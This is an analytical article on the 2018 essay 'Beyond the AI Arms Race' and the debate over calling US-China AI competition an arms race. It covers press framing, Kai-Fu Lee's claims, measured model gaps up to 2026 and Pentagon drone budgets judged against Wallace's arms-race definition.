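# "Beyond the AI Arms Race": the 2018 essay and the case against calling AI competition an arms race

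## How AI competition came to be called an arms race, 2015 to 2018

*Beyond the AI Arms Race* is a review essay that Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding published in *Foreign Affairs* on 16 November 2018. It reviews *AI Superpowers*, in which the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in artificial intelligence. The reviewers thought that Lee overrated China, and worried that exaggerating its strength would make people fearful and more likely to treat AI as a contest in which any Chinese gain is an American loss. By then journalists and defence officials commonly used the phrase "AI arms race", and people have argued ever since over whether it fits.

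Zwetsloot had been a graduate researcher at Yale and Oxford and was a policy analyst at OpenAI in 2018. According to The Org's *Remco Zwetsloot*, he then spent three years at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and has run the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which develops talent for technology policy, since 2022. Toner left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to study Chinese AI in Beijing, then joined CSET at its founding in 2019. An older OECD biography, *Helen Toner*, also lists her as a member of OpenAI's board. CSET announced her appointment as its interim head in *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), but its *Helen Toner* page no longer includes the word "interim". Ding was already writing ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. He now teaches political science at George Washington University and is a senior fellow at the Foreign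 Policy Research Institute, according to FPRI's *Jeffrey Ding*. He discussed his book on technology and great powers in The Wire China's *Jeffrey Ding on the Spread of AI* (2024).

### The terms

An arms race is a rivalry in which states build up military power unusually fast, each in response to the other. The classic example is the naval race between Britain and Germany. Germany began enlarging its fleet in the late 1890s, which alarmed Britain, and both governments spent heavily on new Dreadnought-type battleships until war broke out in 1914.

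That contest was close to zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. Only one navy can be the strongest in the North Sea, so Britain lost whatever rank Germany gained. Most dealings between states are less zero-sum. In *Syllabus*, a reading list on AI and international security that grew out of a research bootcamp at Yale, Zwetsloot (2018) described ordinary bargaining as a situation in which both sides can gain from cooperating but still want different terms.

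Two states can end up in an arms race that neither wants, because steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, gave the early Cold War as an example. The United States and the Soviet Union each armed because they feared that the other might build more powerful nuclear missiles. Meserole, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought AI would make the problem worse because nobody knew how armies would use it in battle or how powerful it would become. A strategist who can't rule out a surprise tactic or a much stronger system has a reason to prepare for both.

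The other two terms describe technologies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, can change every sector of the economy. A dual-use technology has major military and civilian uses; the usual example is nuclear energy, which is used in both power stations and bombs. The categories overlap, and in 2018 writers applied both to AI. But "dual-use" suggests a comparison with reactors and rockets, which governments guard closely, while "general-purpose" suggests one with motors and light bulbs, which firms sell to nearly anyone.

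### From autonomous weapons to national rivalry

An early and prominent use of the phrase was in a warning about actual weapons. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons, which they defined as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition covers an armed quadcopter that searches for people matching a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from others within a day. Computer Weekly's *Technology experts warn of dangers of artificial intelligence arms race* listed Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who led AI work at Google, among the endorsers.

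The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that autonomous weapons would spread because they would be cheap to make. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need rare and expensive materials, so once any major military power pushed ahead, others would follow. Mass production would lower the price, and the weapons would end up on the black market as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its signatories used "arms race" literally, to mean armies acquiring arms. They did not single out China or the United States, and they were asking governments not to start such a race.

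Within about two years, the phrase "arms race" had widened to cover a country's whole effort to develop AI, and China had become the rival Americans talked about most. Part of this story begins in 2016, when a program from the AI company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* (The National Interest, 2019), drawing on Kai-Fu Lee's book, called the defeat a "Sputnik moment" for China. The expression goes back to 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and shocked the United States into creating NASA and spending heavily on science education.

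On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with related industries about ten times as large by 2030.

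American readers could find grounds for alarm in China's plan. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition", seeks to use it to strengthen national defence, and calls for military and civilian researchers to share their results. Most of the text, however, concerns industrial upgrading, ageing, health care and public services, along with the monitoring of society for "social stability". It calls for companies to choose the technical routes. It also admits that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was behind in high-end chips and was short of top talent. These admissions show a government trying to catch up, but the plan alone does not establish whether it was also arming.

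In Washington, China's plan became a reason to act. At a conference in early November 2017, Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, called for a national AI strategy and forecast that China would catch up in about five years. Robert Work, who had recently left the post of deputy defence secretary, agreed that the country needed a strategy. When reporters asked him whether Americans would make such an effort without a shock like Sputnik, he replied, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind" (Breaking Defense, *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now*, 2017). By the end of the month he told CNN (2017) that China's plan was that moment. He and the data firm Govini had just warned, in a report on Pentagon spending, that the American military must "lead the coming revolution, or fall victim to it". The CNN story also mentioned that Vladimir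 Putin had told Russian students in September that the country that led in AI would rule.

These men's proposals were less warlike than the talk around them. Work proposed free university places for promising AI students, who would join a reserve corps in return and could take ordinary jobs at companies such as Facebook. Schmidt wanted the government to admit talented foreigners and gave Iranian computer scientists as an example. Work also wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI, but much of the programme was education and immigration policy. Zachary Cohen's 2017 CNN story opened with an "international competition over artificial intelligence", but its headline was *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how the press writes about AI, opens with "arms race" headlines that *Wired*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg ran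 between August 2017 and November 2018.

### How common the phrase was

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding opened their essay by reporting that Google returned fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018. These figures are rough, because Google's totals are estimates and include reposts of the same article, and the number of pages about AI was growing quickly whatever term writers used. They also noted that the news database LexisNexis was adding an article on the subject almost every week. That is about fifty a year, enough to make the phrase familiar but not ubiquitous.

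In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "rivalry" close to the mention of AI. This competition frame appeared 1,702 times, more often than any of the other three frames they tested (killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush). It appeared 728 times in 2020, equal to only 1.3 percent of that year's articles on AI. Across the full period, more than 95 percent of the AI articles used none of the four frames.

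Imbrie and colleagues found that the competition frame peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, then fell and levelled off. The peak came in the year of the open letter, before China's plan and the American calls for a Sputnik moment. Their measure is broader than the phrase, since it also includes rivalry between companies, and they worked at CSET, where Toner and Zwetsloot had gone, so it is not quite an outside check. Still, it shows that the steep rise in the essay's count of articles about an AI race came mostly from growth in AI coverage overall. The study also found that general news outlets converged on the competition frame while specialist ones, including *Foreign Affairs*, grew more varied.

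### Doubts already in print

In April 2018, months before the essay, Elsa Kania published *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* in Defense One. Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, had helped translate China's 2017 AI plan. She argued that AI is a catch-all name for techniques that help with tasks as different as analysing drone video and predicting when a vehicle needs repair, rather than a weapon or even a single technology. She compared AI with electricity and the steam engine, and thought that lost jobs and widening inequality might unsettle countries more than any weapon would.

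Kania considered military competition among the United States, China and Russia obvious, and she wanted Washington to recruit talent and fund basic research for the long term. She also doubted the remedy proposed in 2015, a ban on autonomous weapons. By mid-April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but armed groups were already using commercial drones, the great powers did not trust one another, and nobody had a good way to verify compliance. She proposed instead that rivals cooperate to prevent accidents. During the Cold War the United States developed permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and later shared the technology openly. Kania thought rival militaries might similarly agree on standards for testing AI systems and on built-in "circuit breakers".

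The political scientist Michael Horowitz made nearly the same comparison but kept the phrase "arms race". His scholarly article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published in May 2018, likened AI to "enabling" technologies such as the combustion engine or electricity rather than to any specific weapon. That September, in *The Algorithms of August* for Foreign Policy, he concluded from this that an AI arms race was coming. He expected many races, as countries and some armed groups adapted software to particular tasks, rather than a single contest between the United States and China.

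Part of Horowitz's evidence was that private investment in AI in North America was between $15 billion and $23 billion in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes that year. During the Cold War, industry had followed government funding, but companies were now investing first, and countries such as Canada, France and Singapore could build on what they made. Horowitz thought the drawback was that more governments would have a stake in regulating AI and more would be tempted to act alone.

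Kania took the comparison with electricity as a reason to drop "arms race" as too simple, while Horowitz took it as a reason to put the term in the plural. Zwetsloot's reading list of July 2018 contains a different objection. Most theories of arms races rest on a tension between spending on arms and spending on other things states want. Zwetsloot suggested that this tension may not exist for some applications of AI, because investment in them can earn a commercial return. He thought researchers could still learn from the older theory, and he noted how little research there was on whether an AI race was taking place. He listed three early papers on the idea and remarked that none went very deep.

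None of this had much effect on the talk in Washington. On 4 November 2018 Meserole recommended combining cooperation and competition, with fairly free trade in AI applications and strict export controls (legal limits on sales abroad) on the hardware behind them, arguing that a limited arms race was better than an all-out one. Two days later the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported from a conference of business and military experts. *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S* (Ignatius 2018) reported that corporate and government leaders agreed China's rapid use of AI ought to jolt the United States into change. The *Foreign Affairs* essay appeared ten days later.

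## The November 2018 essay and how its claims have fared

Zwetsloot and colleagues liked most of Lee's *AI Superpowers*. They thought he was excellent on Chinese technology companies and on what AI would do to jobs. Lee had led Google's Chinese business and Microsoft's research lab in Asia. In the first part of the book, he described how Chinese start-ups went from copying Western products to competing more fiercely than Silicon Valley does, partly by taking on messy physical work. The Chinese review site Dianping, for instance, built its own payment platform and hired scooter riders to deliver meals, while its American counterpart, Yelp, left delivery mostly to restaurants and later narrowed its business to reviews. In the last part, Lee predicted that AI would be able to do 40 to 50 percent of American jobs within a couple of decades.

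The reviewers disagreed with the middle part, on the rivalry between the two countries. Lee credited China with plentiful data, hungry entrepreneurs, capable AI scientists and a helpful government. The reviewers doubted that research had stopped mattering much, that data mattered as much as Lee said, and that the Chinese state spent its money well, but they didn't dispute his point about entrepreneurs.

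### Whether only implementation remained

Lee thought AI had passed from an "age of discovery" to an "age of implementation". In his account, recent progress came almost entirely from one breakthrough, deep learning, a class of algorithms loosely inspired by the connections between neurons in the brain. The remaining work was to turn those algorithms into businesses. Engineers need only be competent to do this, according to Chandler's (2018) summary of the thesis in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*. A country with many good engineers and fewer brilliant researchers would gain from the change.

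Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding answered that deep learning had developed through a series of small and medium-sized innovations on decades-old conceptual foundations, not in a single event, and that these innovations were still coming. They expected labs doing fundamental research to keep advancing in ways that companies chasing quick profits could not, and Lee himself conceded that the United States had a strong advantage in such research.

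"Beyond the AI Arms Race" was right on its main point. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index, and found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, months before the reasoning models came out, so those models can't be the whole explanation. It noted that the labs were also turning to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

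Developers can also now train better models with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that the Beijing start-up Moonshot used about a fifth as many to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the index, while GPT-4 scored no more than 126. Better training data may account for part of that gain, but a gain this large would be hard to explain if the difficult research had been over in 2018.

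The reviewers also inferred that continuing research would favour the United States. This inference has held up less well, because Chinese companies do such research too. Moonshot attributes the jump in performance of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, to its own design changes, including a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and a new form of attention (the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to one another). American companies explain such gains differently, accusing Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

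The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, took the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a counterexample, since Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against copying. This is suggestive at best. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training on top, and another model's outputs could be especially useful at that later stage. The new version shows that Chinese progress continued after copying became harder, but how much copying had contributed before then is still in dispute.

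### Data and computing power

Lee also described a shift from "the age of expertise" to "the age of data". He argued that once a country has enough computing power and engineering talent, the quantity of data determines how well an algorithm works, and that China was the "Saudi Arabia of data". China had more than 800 million internet users, which Chandler put at about three times the population of the United States. They used apps such as WeChat to make payments, book doctors and file taxes.

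Zwetsloot and colleagues accepted that China had more data but questioned how useful it was. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had called big data "overhyped", because many problems don't produce enough of it to train on. Insiders at Tencent, which owns WeChat, had revealed that the company struggled to combine data from its own departments. The reviewers objected mainly to the comparison with oil, because a data set mostly helps with questions about the thing it records, while oil can run any engine. Chinese companies would predict well which news stories Chinese readers want, and would probably stay strong in recognising faces on street cameras, but neither skill would have much effect on the military balance that worried Washington.

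The leading AI systems since then have been language models, which developers train largely on text and computer code, much of it from the public internet. Records of Chinese shopping and taxi rides have not put China ahead in building them, so the reviewers were right about Lee's example. But their general rule now looks too narrow, because a model trained on a broad enough collection of text can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, including many that no one had in mind when collecting the text. Data turned out to be more like oil than the reviewers allowed, though China did not have an unusual abundance of the useful kind.

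Neither side emphasized computing power in 2018. Lee treated it as a threshold to pass, and the reviewers mentioned faster hardware only as one of the things that had helped deep learning advance. Computing power has since become the largest measurable difference between the two countries' models. Most of the 2025 Chinese models that Epoch AI gives estimates for took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch's figures for GPT-5 and for xAI's Grok 4, which it labels speculative, are about 16 and 120 times as high.

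The extra computing power produced only a small lead. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147, compared with 145 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a remark quoted by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found it "surprising" that differences in computing power had not produced a growing margin. Lambert also thinks that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. If so, the index understates the benefit of the extra computing power. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert called the long-term course of the contest more a question of economics than of ability.

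### The chip fund

Lee admired what he called the "techno-utilitarian" style of the Chinese state, which spends billions on chips and robots and tolerates some waste. The reviewers replied that such plans usually under-deliver. Their example was a semiconductor fund advertised at $150 billion, which had invested $12 billion, or 8 percent, since 2014. Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, who disliked the phrase "arms race", had cited the fund as evidence of China's edge in building up strategic industries. The reviewers added that earlier Chinese science megaprojects had often diverted money from good laboratories to well-connected ones.

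The comparison with Samsung is a little loose, since the fund buys stakes in companies while Samsung builds its own factories. A slow start also does not prove that a fund will fail. The Chinese government raised more capital for this one in 2019 and again in 2024, when it raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Yet twelve years after the fund began, 佘 still counts computing power and money among the handicaps of Chinese AI developers. American export controls are partly responsible for the shortage of computing power, so the shortage is weak evidence about how well the fund spent its money. It does suggest that state investment in chips is not what brought China's models close to the American ones.

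### How close China has come

The reviewers quoted Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. These are the target years in China's own AI plan, so Schmidt was in effect predicting that Beijing would meet its targets. Lee gave no date for his own prediction beyond "soon".

Several groups have since estimated the gap by asking how long ago an American model first did as well as a given Chinese one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and in July CAISI (2026) reported on GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared both with American models on hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar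 comparison for Epoch AI in October, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used general scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Measured by | Chinese model | Kind of ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
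| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

All of these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Barry and Raschka were comparing open models with closed ones, and their figures describe China and the United States only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Raschka put the strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, so China leads among open models.

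The size of the gap also depends on the dates used. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had come out. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and counting to that date gives a gap of 53 days. Raschka pointed out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private. For hacking, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 and the two best American models 171, and warned that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

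The reaction to Kimi K3 showed how easily people can misread a single good result. Moonshot unveiled the model on 16 July 2026. It had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding tasks such as web page design. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

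A week after the launch, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint tests of the model's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers also gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never used them to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41.

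The same thing happened in October on a smaller scale. Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Schmidt's second date was clearly wrong. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four. The first date falls before that series starts, but China is unlikely to have drawn level in 2020 and then dropped back by 2023. The forecast for 2030 is still open. Lee's prediction is strictly still open too, because Chandler reported it as one for "within a decade", which runs to 2028. Lee's claim also covered deployment,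 and none of these tests measures how widely companies and people use AI.

The reviewers gave no figure of their own, so their claims are harder to score. They said that Lee overestimated China and, judging by the eight years since, he did. But a reader of the essay would hardly have guessed that Chinese start-ups would trail the American frontier by a matter of months, with a fraction of the computing power, and lead the world in models that anyone can download. More than one company was responsible. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more and more companies competing at the top.

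### The argument against racing

In their last pages Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding moved from whether Lee was right to what his book might do. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Exaggerating China's strength makes people more inclined to see AI as a zero-sum contest.
2. That view encourages a return to a Cold War mindset.
3. Governments with such a mindset may deploy accident-prone weapons too early, or spread dangerous capabilities without meaning to.
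4. A full return to the Cold War mindset would therefore probably harm national security, and society at large.

The essay asserts most of this with little evidence. For the first step it cites press coverage, such as a headline in *The Economist* that summed up Lee's thesis as "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail". That shows how journalists read the book. Some politicians read it too (Senator Mark Warner recommended it that year), but the essay doesn't name an official who changed a policy because of it or the wider talk of a race. For the third step it gives no example of a weapon that a government fielded too soon or a capability that leaked. The risks are plausible, and one can't expect much more from a short book review, but a reader who doubted them in 2018 would have found little here to change their mind.

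Some of the steps have also held up better than others. The first depends on China being weaker than people say, and it is less convincing now that the measured gap is three to eight months than it was when Schmidt was predicting Chinese dominance. The third doesn't depend on China's strength, because a weapon that fails unexpectedly is dangerous whether the rival is three months or three years behind. Some people, however, see a close contest as a reason to hurry.

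Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledged that Lee had given much the same warning himself. In his final chapter, he wrote that talk of AI races could lead to zero-sum thinking and deprive both countries of gains they might have shared. They agreed with him but complained that the warning came "too little, too late" in a book with that title and tone. They advised him to write more about American strengths and to admit how uncertain everyone was about AI.

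"Beyond the AI Arms Race" favoured public money for basic research and development, measures against illicit technology transfer, and regulation that would support the industry. Schmidt and Work would have agreed with much of this. The essay did not rule out a Cold War approach, but it said that policymakers who chose one should know the dangers and rely on solid intelligence.

The idea that AI is a general-purpose technology hardly figures in this argument, though people often remember the essay for it. The term appears once, in the summary of Lee's chapter on jobs. According to that summary, steam engines and electricity, "other general-purpose technologies", created work for less skilled people by breaking skilled crafts into simple tasks, whereas Lee expected AI to favour the highly skilled. The reviewers drew no conclusion from this about arms races. The idea otherwise appears only in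 a line they quoted from Lee's final chapter, which compares international competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. They did not argue that AI is the wrong kind of thing to have an arms race over. Horowitz had come nearer to that argument in Foreign Policy two months earlier, and Toner made it in full from 2019.

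## The general-purpose technology argument and the spending test, from 2019

On 7 June 2019, Toner and Ding testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. Toner argued that military uses are only a small part of a general-purpose technology's value, so the United States would lose more than it gained by restricting AI broadly to hold back the Chinese military.

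When a government bans the export of missile guidance systems, the customers it turns away wanted missiles, and a few manufacturers lose sales. A method for recognising objects in images can also help to aim a missile, but hospitals use it to read scans and farmers use it to spot diseased crops. A rule that keeps the method from an army also keeps it from these hospitals and farmers, unless officials can tell the users apart.

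Toner also thought that broad restrictions would harm the country that imposed them. They would slow its research, because AI researchers build on papers and code from many countries, and they would drive away talent. Foreign students fill a large share of places in American computer science graduate programmes, and researchers who can't get visas or work freely with colleagues abroad can take jobs in Toronto or London instead. Some would go to China, bringing knowledge that the restrictions were meant to keep from it.

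She accepted narrower controls and borrowed criteria for choosing them from Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy. Sacks and Lorand Laskai had argued in 2018 for a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government should pick a few technologies and guard them strictly. A published algorithm is a poor candidate because anyone can already read it. Few companies can make advanced chips, so those are a better candidate. The US government began restricting their sale to China in 2022.

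The case for restricting a technology depends not just on the size of its military share but also on how much damage that part could do and whether officials can separate it from the rest. Most of the value of nuclear technology may well lie in electricity and medicine, yet governments guard uranium enrichment closely because a single bomb does so much harm. Toner's argument is strong against general restrictions on AI research but much weaker against a control on one scarce component.

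Ding's testimony assessed China's strength in AI, repeating the essay's case against Lee in more detail. He compared China and the United States on their scientific inputs and results, their positions in different layers of the industry (from chips and basic software up to finished applications), and their abilities in subfields such as computer vision. He concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States, which still had better research and a stronger position in the foundational layers.

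### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that a general-purpose technology adds most to the power of the country that spreads it most widely, whether or not that country invented it. The usual explanation is that a country gains by dominating a new industry early, while profits are high, but Ding argued that general-purpose technologies raise productivity only after many industries have adopted them, which takes decades. This diffusion depends more on large numbers of competent engineers and on links between universities and industry than on a few brilliant laboratories.

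One of his cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Judged by breakthroughs, Germany looked like the stronger challenger, since its chemical companies dominated the world market for synthetic dyes. But American firms did better at spreading machine tools, which they used to make interchangeable parts for sewing machines, bicycles, farm equipment and eventually cars. American colleges and technical schools trained the mechanical engineers who could adapt the tools to each trade. The United States became richer and more productive than Germany, even though Germany kept its lead in dyes.

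If Ding is right, being a few months ahead with the best model matters less than how many hospitals, factories and offices can use a slightly older one. Lee would then also deserve some credit that the reviewers withheld in 2018. He had said that applying AI would matter more than making new discoveries. Ding came to agree about general-purpose technologies, but he thinks China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

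The theory is based on a handful of industrial revolutions, and it explains economic power over decades. It can't rule out a military contest in the meantime, since Germany and Britain were racing to build battleships while the United States was overtaking both. It would also fail for AI if an early lead gave its holder a decisive advantage, as some people in American policy later came to believe.

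### Wallace's definition and Scharre's figure

Whether states are in an arms race is partly a question about money. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to answer it that way. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, started from Toner's premise that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. He accepted that armies were adopting AI all the same, and so turned to a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace had published in 1979. It sets out several conditions:

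1. The rivals have roughly comparable capabilities, and each bases its foreign and defence policy largely on the other's.
2. Military spending grows abnormally fast in both countries at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as much as 20 or 25.
3. The military rivalry causes this growth, and domestic pressures do not.

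Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the first condition, but he rejected the label because of the second. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies were investing much more, but Scharre pointed out that counting their money would weaken the case for calling it an *arms* race, because most of it did not go into weapons.

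The conclusion was reasonable for 2021, but the 0.7 percent figure does not quite fit the test. Wallace measured how fast total military spending grows, while Scharre gave the share that went to AI in a single year. AI spending could grow very quickly and still barely affect the total. To lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent in one year, it would have had to rise from $5 billion to about $40 billion. Scharre's figure therefore shows that AI was not driving an arms race in Wallace's sense, but not whether the two militaries were racing each other in AI.

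### The test in 2026

An updated calculation could start with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that oversees drones and the software that lets them operate together. It absorbed Replicator, a programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones. DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

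Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so one party can enact it alone. Republicans were already doubtful in June, when Senator Mitch McConnell, who leads the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, told a hearing that there would be no such bill (Breaking Defense, 2026). In July, House Republicans drew up a smaller bill with $60 billion for the whole Pentagon, compared with the $350 billion President Trump had requested, according to Alabama Daily News' *Rogers backs smaller Pentagon funds in party-line bill*.

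In mid-October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for the special money, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). By 19 November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Four days later Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" to pass one. Congress had not settled the regular budget for 2027 either.

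The regular bills would give DAWG much less. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 16 November. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the group, which makes about $4 billion if the committee also kept the $1 billion in the Pentagon's regular request. The House Appropriations Committee would provide $1 billion.

| | Money for DAWG | Compared with 2026 | Share of the defence budget |
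|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | $0.23 billion | – | 0.02% |
| Pentagon request for 2027 | $54.6 billion | 242 times | 3.8% |
| Senate committee's bill | About $4 billion | 18 times | 0.4% |
| House committee's bill | $1 billion | 4 times | 0.1% |

Even the requested increase was smaller than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion brought together "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training, so part of the increase is existing drone work that had been counted elsewhere. The group would also have had up to five years to spend the money. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $10.7 billion a year, or about 0.7 percent of the budget the Pentagon requested, the same share that Scharre had considered far too small.

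DAWG's budget also does not measure military AI. A drone that a soldier flies with a handset can contain almost no AI, and AI software that sorts satellite images for analysts would appear elsewhere in the budget. Scharre's $5 billion covered AI research across the whole Pentagon, so a fall from 0.7 percent in 2020 to 0.4 percent in the Senate bill would not mean that American military AI had shrunk.

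The result is less favorable on Wallace's own measure, total spending. The Congressional Research Service put the Pentagon's 2027 request at $1.45 trillion, 44 percent more than the $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026, which would have easily passed the threshold. Without the special bill, the request is about $1.1 trillion, up 9 percent before inflation. Coons expected a final figure closer to $1 trillion, which would mean almost no growth.

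But the 2026 total already included $151.5 billion of one-off money from an earlier reconciliation law. The regular budget that year was about $858 billion and had barely grown since 2025. American military spending is therefore on course to rise by roughly 8 to 13 percent a year from 2025 to 2027, before inflation, depending on whether Coons or the Senate committee is right. After inflation, that is faster than Wallace's normal rate and close to his threshold.

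These are sums that Congress makes available, whereas Wallace counted money spent, which changes more slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the earlier one-off money almost a year after the law passed. Actual spending has probably risen more smoothly than the budgets did.

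AI explains little of this growth. DAWG's extra money would be about 2 percent of the increase in regular spending under the Senate bill. Even in the special request, the Defense Department's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) put $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", compared with $113.1 billion for minerals, factories and the rest of the industrial base and another $47 billion for munitions.

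Wallace's third condition would require rivalry with China to have caused the increase, which is also doubtful. The Senate committee names Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China. Rogers wanted any special bill to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. On drones, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's forces, spoke of the lessons of Ukraine (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fear of China surely contributed, but we can't tell how much from the budget figures.

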